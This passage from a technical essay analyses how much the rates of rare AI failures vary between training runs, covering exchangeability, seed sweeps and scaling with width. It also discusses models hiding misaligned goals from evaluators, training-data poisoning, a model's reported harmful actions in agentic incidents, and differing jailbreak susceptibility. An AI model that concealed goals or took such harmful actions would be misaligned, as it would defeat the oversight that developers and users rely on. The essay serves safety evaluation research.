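independent runs. Eight models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. For predicting the next model in the same lineage, though, the correlation is an advantage, because it is what makes the earlier members relevant. A parent and its direct successor are probably also more alike than two models several versions apart, so exchangeability can fail even within a single lab.

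### Conditional and partial exchangeability

An analyst who cannot assume exchangeability can instead assume conditional exchangeability. Let xⱼ be what the analyst knows about run j, such as its size, date and data. The runs are conditionally exchangeable if permuting them, with each run keeping its own xⱼ, leaves the joint probability of the failure rates unchanged. In practice, analysts usually apply this assumption by regressing the failure rates on the known differences.

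Partial exchangeability, another idea of de Finetti's, deals with groups. One may permute runs within a group without changing the probabilities, but not swap runs between groups. If the groups are labs, a common model for run j of lab i is

θᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the lab's own deviation from the overall mean, with standard deviation τ_lab, and bᵢⱼ is the deviation of one run from its lab's average, with standard deviation τ_within. The labs are now exchangeable with one another, and so are the runs within each.

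This model's predictions for a new run depend on how long a record the lab has. If τ_lab = 1 and τ_within = 0.5, the analyst knows aᵢ fairly well for a lab with a long record, and the 95th percentile for the rare-failure rate of its next run is about 2.3 times that lab's median. For a lab with no record, the prediction includes both sources of variation, so the standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, and the 95th percentile is 6.3 times the overall median.

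Finer groups make exchangeability easier to defend but leave fewer runs to learn from. Only a handful of labs train frontier models, so any estimate of τ_lab is very uncertain, and splitting each lab's runs by lineage or generation soon leaves groups of two or three runs. If a group must match a new frontier run on everything its developers know about it, the new run is its only member, which is the reference class problem again. At some point the analyst has to pool runs that differ in known ways and argue that those differences matter little for the failure in question.

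### How a developer argues from earlier models

Anthropic makes such a claim in its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview. It argues that its previous frontier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared after release if any of them had been pursuing such goals. No such signs appeared. Anthropic infers that its development process, which it also used for Mythos Preview, tends to produce models without dangerous goals of this kind, at least when they are broadly similar to the earlier ones.

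Anthropic gives this "continuity argument" less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. It still considers the argument valid for the aspects of development most relevant to alignment, and has a "moderately strong prior belief" that the process would not produce coherent misaligned goals. In statistical terms, this is a claim of conditional exchangeability with a wider spread for the new run, though Anthropic doesn't quantify the reduction in weight, and some of the supporting text is redacted.

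The number of clean predecessors gives only limited assurance about the next run. The 3/n bound applies to runs as well as to prompts, with each model counting once, but a small n requires the exact formula. If ten exchangeable runs have all been free of dangerous goals, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that have them is 26%. A developer who believes the true share is far lower is relying on knowledge of how the training works, or on failed attempts to produce the problem deliberately. Anthropic has made such attempts and reports that small changes to its production training did not readily create coherent or subtle misalignment. But it did that work on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it says Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits confidence that the findings carry over.

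The inference also depends on the earlier models having actually been clean, not just having looked clean. Anthropic defends this assumption by pointing to those models' limited ability to conceal things. That defence gets weaker with each generation, because more capable models may be better at concealment, which would make a clean record less informative. Anthropic also admits that it cannot definitively rule out deliberate corruption of the training data. Poisoning one run's data would make that run differ from its predecessors in a way that their record doesn't cover.

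In the same update, Anthropic writes that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", and that its assessment therefore does not trivially extend to similar later models. This claim and an argument from continuity can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, if they concern different failures. Coherent hidden goals may be absent from every run of a given process while the rate of reckless shortcuts varies widely between runs. The record of Mythos 5 fits that reading. The model's willingness to take harmful actions was far outside the range of earlier Claude models, yet Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

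## How much do runs differ when only the random seed changes?

A frontier run could belong to several populations of runs. The easiest to sample is reruns of one recipe with new seeds, provided the models are small. Researchers have done this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks vary little between such runs, but individual answers and scores on some narrow or unusual tests vary much more.

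### Seed sweeps in pretraining

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) called a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supplied 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, each pretrained with a different seed. One experiment trained several pronoun-resolving systems on top of each copy and measured the correlation between their errors and gender stereotypes. The averages for the copies centred on 0.45 with a spread of 0.11, compared with the spread of about 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. One copy was a clear outlier, and it remained one after the researchers trained 25 more systems on top of each of several copies.

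*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a larger sweep. It added nine runs with new seeds to an existing run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs. Every run used the same text and hyperparameters. The seed changed the starting weights and how the software packed documents into training sequences.

At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The researchers called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in training error). Their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. This difference would have been of little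 use as a warning, because the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final performance until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

Both outliers in the 50 runs were among the ten runs at the largest size. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the share of unstable runs at that size is 3% to 56%. The normal curve in the two-level model also fits poorly when most runs cluster tightly and a few are far away.

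Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models, with 7 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens (word fragments), keeping the data order fixed and changing only the starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for about 60 hours. The table gives some of their results, with standard deviations across seeds averaged over 21 points during training and mean scores taken from the end of training.

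| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Standard error of one model's score (points) | Standard deviation across seeds (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
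| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The last column converts the standard deviation approximately to the scale of τ by dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the mean score. This tends to overstate τ_seed, because part of the spread comes from the limited number of test questions, but the largest value is still only 0.15. If a rare failure varied that little between seeds, a run at the 95th percentile would fail only 1.3 times as often as the median run. For comparison, the standard deviation across eight Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise was about 1.0. However, the scores in the table are capability scores of base models, so they don't show how much a safety failure varies after post-training.

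Madaan and colleagues point out that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model's score. That comparison makes the runs look more alike than they are, because the interval extends about two standard errors either way. It is fairer to compare the standard deviation across seeds with one standard error. If ten runs had the same true accuracy and made their errors independently, the standard deviation of their scores on a shared test should not exceed one standard error. On Big Bench Hard and MATH it did, which suggests real differences between the runs.

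The spread across seeds also depends on the format of the test. In the standard version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models choose a lettered option. The ten models scored close to chance in this format, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.57 points. When the same models instead completed the question with the text of an answer, their scores rose and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

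*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) compares only three seeds, but it reports results for narrower skills. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times, changing the starting weights and the data order. The runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, a range of 0.5 points. On BLiMP, a test of identifying which of two sentences is grammatical, they scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3, a range of 1.6 points. Within BLiMP, scores ranged over 6.9 points on the quantifiers section and 8.0 points on the section covering words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

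Some of this may reflect when the researchers took the measurement. BLiMP scores also fluctuate within a single run, and Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over six checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, to smooth them. In one longer run, the BLiMP score fell from 79.5 to 64.4 between two checkpoints while the average over the ten benchmarks rose. Stopping that run slightly earlier would have produced a model with a very different BLiMP score, even with the same seed.

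### Why averages agree when answers differ

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared runs answer by answer using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ between two runs of the same size was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this means two models chose the same option about 62% of the time.

Runs can disagree on many individual questions and still have nearly equal average scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and every run gets the same 400 right and the same 300 wrong, while its results on the other 300 are independent coin tosses. Runs then score about 55%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but on about 150 questions one of any two runs will be right and the other wrong.

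Two models could each fail on 1% of prompts without having a single failing prompt in common. The spread between runs, τ, therefore depends on how broad the set of prompts is. On one prompt, one run may nearly always refuse and another nearly always comply, so τ is large. But over a million varied prompts, the same two runs may have almost the same failure rate. A recipe therefore has a separate τ_seed for each kind of failure and each distribution of prompts.

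Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured this for image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train thousands of times. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

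Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring runs were really better. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Most of their advantage on the first half came from the particular images in it.

The mathematics separates the two kinds of variation. Let V be the variance, across runs, of the true error rate on the whole distribution of images. For each image x, let εₓ be the share of runs that get it wrong, and let A be the average of εₓ(1 − εₓ) over images. With n test images, the expected variance of the measured error rate across runs is

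(1 − 1/n)V + A/n.

The second term is present even if all runs are equally good, and it shrinks as the test set grows. In Jordan's experiment it had a standard deviation of 0.145 points, accounting for nearly all of the observed 0.149. That left a standard deviation of only 0.033 points for the true error rate.

This supports the view that seeds hardly matter for average performance, provided that training is long enough and stable. When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to 4, the standard deviation of the true error rate rose to 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, which is known to be unstable in fine-tuning.

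The exception that matters for safety is unusual inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Results on two other sets of unusual images also varied much more than results on the ordinary photographs.

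Jordan leaves the reason open, but the mathematics narrows it down. V equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen inputs, so it is close to zero when an error on one input barely helps predict errors on others, and large when errors come in groups. Underspecification could plausibly explain the groups. Training on photographs does little to favor one way of handling sketches over another, so runs may settle on different ways, each of which affects many sketches at once.

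Many safety failures probably resemble the sketches more than the photographs. Suppose 1,000 prompts all use the same trick to get past a model's refusals, and each prompt works on 1% of runs. If the successes are independent, nearly every run fails on about ten prompts, and the failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across runs. If the trick either works on every prompt or on none, 99 runs in 100 never fail and one always does. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points.

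A developer who sees stable benchmark scores across seeds therefore can't assume that the rate of a rare failure is just as stable. The sweeps described here include few direct tests of anything like a safety failure. The gender bias scores in PolyPythias varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this is because the bias tests are small and of poor quality.

### Hardware noise and resampled answers

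Runs with identical seeds can still diverge because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Because it rounds as it adds, the totals can differ in their last digits, and training can magnify these differences. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed. Jordan replicated the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

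If this holds for language models, hardware noise doesn't add to τ_seed. Either the seed or hardware noise alone would produce the usual spread between runs, so a developer who repeated a frontier run with the old seed would in effect get a new draw. It would also mean that Madaan and colleagues lost little by varying only the starting weights. However, some earlier studies of image classifiers found that starting weights matter more than data order, and at least one found the reverse.

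"Seed" can also mean a sampling seed. A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, and the sampling seed fixes those choices. Changing it gives a new answer from the same trained model, so comparing the answers doesn't measure how training runs differ.

Sampling the same model repeatedly can produce large variation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

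At temperature zero a model always picks its most likely next word, so the sampling seed should have no effect. The labels still changed on 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes the changes to hardware noise and to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels. For one of the four models, inconsistent labelling alone explained at least 9 of the 81 changes.

The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted material had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A request's labels counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared the most common label.

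To isolate the effect of training, a researcher needs several answers to each request from each run, and can then check whether answers from different runs disagree more often than answers from the same run. If two runs answer each request only once and the labels on their answers differ for a tenth of the requests, the researcher can't tell how much of that difference comes from training, because two batches of answers from a single model might differ almost as much.

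Small tests of reasoning have the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each with different sampling seeds and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The top figure looks more like a range than a standard deviation, because one of the tests has 30 questions, and 30 independent answers cannot give a standard deviation above about 9 points. Either way, on a test this small, two equally good training runs could easily score several points apart if each is evaluated only once.

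### How well a few runs pin down τ

Even with perfect measurements, a small sweep gives only a rough estimate of τ. Suppose the true log-odds of failure in k runs come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and their sample standard deviation is s. Then (k − 1)s²/τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the intervals below. The last column shows what they imply for a rare failure if s is 0.5.

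| Runs | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of s | 95th percentile of the failure rate, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 1.5 to 176 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 1.6 to 11 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

Three runs aren't enough to distinguish a recipe whose bad runs are slightly worse than usual from one whose bad runs are a hundred times worse. Ten runs are far more useful, and going from 10 to 25 helps less than going from 3 to 10. At the model size Madaan and colleagues used, 25 runs would take about 380,000 GPU-hours. Estimates from ten runs can still be uncertain. In their results, the standard deviation across seeds on HumanEval averaged 1.11 points over training but was 1.75 at the final checkpoint.

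In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested whether training a model first on artificial sequences of matched brackets helps it learn a natural language with less text. For their smallest models, they ran three seeds for each of 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). All three runs showed a gain in 20 combinations and a loss in 6. In the other 22, the technique appeared to help or hurt depending on the seed.

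If the technique did nothing and each run were an independent coin toss, we would expect about 6 consistent gains, 6 consistent losses and 36 mixed results. The 20 consistent gains are good evidence that it sometimes works, but the 6 consistent losses could easily be luck. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a similar technique on their 3-billion-parameter model and found steadier gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds. They used much larger training batches, which they think reduced the noise.

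The intervals in the table also depend on runs being normally distributed, and outliers can make them badly misleading. If only three of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters had been trained, chosen at random, there would have been a 47% chance of including neither outlier. Those three runs would have looked nearly identical, and even the upper end of the interval for τ might have been too low.

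Estimates of rare failure rates also contain sampling noise, whose variance on the log-odds scale is about 1/y for a run with y failures. With 20 failures per run, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, which would almost completely hide a τ of 0.1. To reduce the sampling variance to a tenth of τ² when τ is 0.1, evaluators would need about 1,000 failures per run. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, that takes 100 million prompts per run.

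## Does the spread between small runs predict the spread between large ones?

Seed sweeps are affordable only for fairly small models, so estimating τ_seed for a frontier run requires extrapolating from them. A well-developed theory predicts that runs become more alike as networks get wider, but measurements on real models support it only for some quantities. The quantities whose spread does shrink are mostly averages, which are poor predictors of rare failures.

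### Why wider networks should differ less

A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Each neuron starts with random weights. If a network's output is the average of N neurons that behave independently, each with variance σ², the output has variance σ²/N. Training complicates this because all the neurons adjust to the same errors and so become linked. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, worked out how randomness in the starting weights carries through training. To a first approximation the same law survives:

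Var f(x) ≈ C(x) / N.

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and the variance is across random starting weights. C(x) depends on the input, the training data and the length of training, but not on width.

Making the model 16 times wider therefore divides the variance by 16 and the standard deviation by 4. In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wider model has about 256 times as many parameters. If τ_seed followed the same rule, a value of 0.5 in the small model would become 0.125 in the large one. A large run at the 95th percentile would then have 1.2 times the median rate of a rare failure, compared with 2.3 times for a small run.

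The law assumes that developers adjust the starting weights and learning rates to the width by rules known as μP or the mean-field parameterisation, which keep every layer learning however wide it gets. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested such networks on images and text. The variance due to starting weights again fell in inverse proportion to width, and the predictions of wide networks matched even on individual inputs. The width needed was about 128 for simple images, 512 for ImageNet and 4,000 for Wikipedia text.

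Networks of different widths agreed best early in training. On the harder tasks, narrow networks later fell further and further behind wide ones. Late in training, the loss (the average prediction error that training reduces) still approached a limit as width increased, but at a rate that varied with the task and differed clearly from the theoretical 1/width. Most of the gap came from narrow networks being worse on average, since combining the outputs of many narrow networks didn't match a single wide one. A small model can therefore be a misleading proxy for a large one even after averaging over many seeds.

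Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed as they increased width, and caution that their result may not extend to increasing both together, which is what developers usually do. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covers that case, using transformers of 10 to 80 million parameters. After rescaling, the loss curves for different sizes lay almost on top of each other. For much of training they were closer together than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different seeds. This is good evidence that average loss stays predictable when size and training time grow together. It is weaker evidence that runs become alike, because the rescaling divides each curve by that run's own final loss, which removes much of the chance variation between runs.

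The variance also depends on the amount of data. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that in a simple two-layer network of width N trained on P examples, it grows as P/N, and their approximation breaks down once P is comparable to N. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288, and large language models now train on trillions of tokens. The comparison is loose because real text has far more structure than the data in that calculation, but frontier training is still far from the conditions in which the 1/width law is most reliable.

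### Depth can cancel the benefit of width

Variance also builds up from layer to layer. In the plain networks that Roberts and Yaida (2021) analyse in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, random fluctuations depend on the ratio of depth to width, so making such a network sixteen times as wide and sixteen times as deep would not reduce them.

Transformers are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) shows that fluctuations in a residual network don't grow with depth if each correction is divided by the square root of the depth. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) finds that in another residual design, the spread of outputs before training does depend on the depth-to-width ratio. Outsiders generally don't know which case is closer to a given frontier model.

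The difference matters even over a modest range of sizes. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained language models from 48 million parameters (12 layers, width 384) to 1.7 billion (24 layers, width 2,048). The largest model has 36 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the 1/width law predicts that its standard deviation across seeds should be only 2.3 times smaller. If the depth-to-width ratio determines the variance instead, the standard deviation should be only 1.6 times smaller.

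### Measurements at several sizes

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared runs from the PolyPythias sweep, using five seeds at each of its five model sizes. They measured how far apart two runs were by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities at 4,662 places in ordinary text. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

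The distance between runs went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every run gave nearly equal probability to all tokens.
- By about step 256, the runs had learned how common each token is and had become very similar.
- They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways.
- After that, they slowly became more alike again.

Runs of larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest hardly reconverged, and finished about as far apart as they had started. Loss kept falling throughout at every size, even while runs were moving apart, so falling loss isn't a sign that runs are becoming more similar.

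The reconvergence was also uneven. Runs ended up close together on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On infrequent tokens, they ended up further apart than at the start of training, when their predictions were all nearly uniform. This is a concern for anyone studying rare failures, because runs differed most in unusual contexts.

The spread between BERT models changes much less with size. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size. Pairs of the smallest models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10.7% of answers, and pairs of the largest disagreed on 10.1%, although the largest were about 10 points more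 accurate.

The largest BERT in that study was four times as wide as the smallest and six times as deep. Between those sizes, the standard deviation of each prediction should halve under the 1/width law but increase slightly under a depth-to-width rule. The nearly constant disagreement fits the depth-to-width rule somewhat better, but the evidence is weak because fine-tuning also added variation. Models that shared a pretraining seed but not a fine-tuning seed disagreed on 7.2% of answers at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest.

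Image generators provide the clearest case of spread not shrinking as models grow. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred networks, with about 20 to 25 seeds at each of four sizes. They scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. At every size and checkpoint they examined, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score, with a median of 1.3%. At the end of training, it was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.42% for the largest.

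### Absolute and relative spread

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers express the spread. In the image generators, the average FID roughly halved between 200,000 and 2 million training steps. The absolute standard deviation also fell, but the ratio between the two stayed in the same narrow range.

*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) gives similar figures for models trained on descriptions of molecules, with five seeds per size. From the smallest model to the largest, the standard deviation of the loss on held-out data fell from 0.0053 to 0.0011. But the average loss also fell, from 0.470 to 0.136, so the standard deviation as a share of the average fell only from 1.1% to 0.8%. On the training data, that share fell more, from 1.4% to 0.3%. These figures leave out a training session that diverged, which would matter to anyone concerned about outliers.

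τ is on the log-odds scale, so for rare failures it measures relative spread. Suppose the small runs of a recipe fail on 1% of prompts, give or take 0.5 percentage points, and the large runs fail on 0.01%, give or take 0.005 percentage points. The absolute spread is a hundred times smaller for the large runs, but τ is the same, and so is the ratio of a bad run's failure rate to a typical run's.

### Different sources of randomness

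The 1/width law concerns random starting weights, but changing the seed usually changes the order of the data as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two effects in language models with 300 million parameters, with five models trained for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to distinguish these figures, but the results suggest that either source alone can produce most of the spread.

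Making starting weights irrelevant might therefore do little to reduce the spread between runs if data order still mattered as much. If half the variance shrank as 1/width and the other half stayed fixed, a network sixteen times as wide would have a standard deviation only 27% lower, compared with 75% lower if all the variance shrank. Some theoretical work on two-layer networks suggests that width may also reduce sensitivity to data order, but this is less well established.

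Training an image generator has another source of randomness, because it adds fresh noise to the images at every step. When Dufour and colleagues varied only this noise, they got 77% of the full standard deviation across seeds. Varying only the starting weights gave 67%, and varying only the data order gave 51%. They argue that the spread persists in larger models because the noise is new at every step, so width doesn't average it away. This is plausible, but they measured the sources separately at only one model size.

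Ordinary language-model pretraining has no such added noise, so the image result doesn't transfer directly. Reinforcement learning may be a closer match, because the model learns from its own partly random answers, which adds randomness throughout training however wide the network is. If that randomness has lasting effects, the final stages of a frontier run could vary more than its pretraining.

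Dufour and colleagues also retrained one model 24 times with every seed fixed, leaving only hardware noise. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05, compared with 0.44 when all the seeds varied. In image classifiers, however, even a tiny change can have as much effect as a new seed. Whether rerunning a model with the same seed counts as a new draw therefore seems to depend on the type of model and on what one measures.

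### Learning rate and batch size

Developers usually change the learning rate and batch size with model size, and both settings also affect the spread. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step, and the batch size is how much data the model sees before each step. High learning rates and small batches both make training noisier. In a model with about 50 million parameters, Ajroldi and colleagues found that either one could make the standard deviation of the loss across seeds up to three times as large. Under the 1/width law, reducing it threefold would take a network nine times as wide.

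Ajroldi and colleagues also found that the measurement error due to a limited test set falls as models get larger and train for longer, but this doesn't mean that runs become more alike. They measured the effect of the seed only at the smallest size, with five runs. At the best settings, the total standard deviation was 0.0027, and the standard deviation from measurement error alone was about 0.0006. Because variances add, nearly all of the spread came from the seed.

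The best settings also change with scale. According to their fitted formulas, going from that small model, trained on 6 billion tokens, to one with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, reduces the best learning rate to about a third and increases the best batch size tenfold. Both changes should make training less noisy, so large runs could be more alike than small ones because of how developers train them, with width contributing little. The three large-batch runs of Yamaguchi and colleagues agreed closely, which fits this explanation.

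A developer who extrapolates from a small sweep needs to know how the sweep's learning rate, batch size and depth compare with those of the frontier run. Even a consistent trend across several sizes could reverse if the developer trains the large model more aggressively than they assumed when extrapolating.

### From average loss to rare failures

Even if runs of a large model have nearly identical average losses, they could have very different rates of a rare failure, partly because rare cases barely affect an average. If one token in 10,000 comes from a certain kind of context, a one-unit increase in a run's loss on those tokens raises its average loss by only 0.0001. That is less than a twentieth of the spread between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured.

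The width law applies to each individual prediction, so runs of a wide enough network should agree even on rare inputs. But C(x) differs between inputs and may be far larger for an unusual prompt than for a common one. If so, the network has to be much wider before runs agree on the unusual prompt. The results on infrequent tokens also suggest this, though they come from small models.

A failure is also often a matter of crossing a threshold, and this can magnify small differences. Imagine that a model fails whenever some internal score, such as how strongly it leans towards refusing a harmful request, drops below a certain level. Across prompts the score has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each run shifts the whole distribution by a random amount with standard deviation s. If the median run fails with probability p, and its average score is z above the threshold, then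 for small shifts

τ ≈ s × φ(z) / (p(1 − p)),

where φ is the normal density. For rare failures the multiplier φ(z)/(p(1 − p)) is a little more than z, so it grows as failures become rarer. The table compares a small network with one that is four times as wide, which means about sixteen times as many parameters at the same depth.

| Network | Median failure rate | s | τ | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
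|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Wide, no safer | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Wide, much safer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Wide, much safer, same s | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 4.1 |

In the third row the scores follow the 1/width law exactly, yet τ barely falls, because the failure has moved further into the tail. In the last row s stays the same and τ rises by two thirds. The larger model is far safer in both rows, but its typical failure rate is a worse guide to what another run would do than the halving of s would suggest. (Real failures needn't follow a normal curve, and some may appear in certain runs and be entirely absent from others.)

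Small models with nearly equal pretraining loss can generalize very differently when fine-tuned. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about distances and other relations between cities, changing only the starting weights and data order. Their final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities, using examples that came entirely from the Americas or entirely from the rest of the world. On test questions that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%.

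Only 15 of the 278 runs scored 30% or more, and two of those were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, about what chance would give. Accuracy on questions like those in the fine-tuning data did little to identify the high scorers either, because runs that failed on the mixed questions often did just as well on these. Neither the loss nor an ordinary test would have revealed the spread, though its size may not carry over to a frontier model because the task is artificial and the models are tiny.

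Larger models trained on real text show a smaller version of the same gap. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Average prediction error on Wikipedia text and accuracy on HellaSwag were relatively stable across seeds, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed.

### What nobody has measured

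The language-model evidence on how spread changes with size comes mainly from PolyPythias, whose largest models have 410 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 2,000 times larger. The seed sweep at 7 billion parameters covers only one size, so it can't show a trend. No published sweep of complete pretraining runs seems to use a larger model.

Repeated training runs are published mostly for small models, and the obvious reason is cost. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, measures variation across seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. Developers may have unpublished results from larger repeats. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 with earlier run-to-run variance, which suggests that it has some.

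One cheaper substitute for repeating a run is to measure how much scores fluctuate between its last checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. On benchmarks where scores varied more between these models, they also tended to fluctuate more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. The team therefore used fluctuation between checkpoints to measure noise in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

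A frontier developer could do this with almost no extra compute, and it should help identify unreliable tests. But it can't replace τ_seed, because the correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, not that the two kinds of spread are equally large. The last checkpoints of a run also share their starting weights and nearly all of their training history. If a flaw appears early in a run and persists, those checkpoints will all have it, and the fluctuation between them will be small.

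The lack of data on harmful behaviour is at least as serious a gap. The studies that compare several sizes measure loss, agreement between predictions, benchmark accuracy or image quality. None measures how the rate of deception, sabotage or compliance with harmful requests varies across complete runs at more than one size, let alone failures as rare as one in 100,000. An experiment that repeated both pretraining and post-training, with ten seeds at each of three sizes, could begin to show whether τ for such failures falls with size, even if the largest size were far below frontier scale.

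## Can fine-tunes of one base model stand in for whole new runs?

Repeating only the post-training takes far less compute than repeating a whole run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter model and about 30 for each round of post-training. But if a developer post-trained one base model ten times with different seeds, the spread between the ten results would underestimate τ_seed, because all ten models inherit whatever happened by chance in the one pretraining run. The size of the underestimate depends heavily on the behaviour being measured.

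### Splitting the variance

Write the log-odds of failure for one finished model as a sum:

θ = μ + a + b + c.

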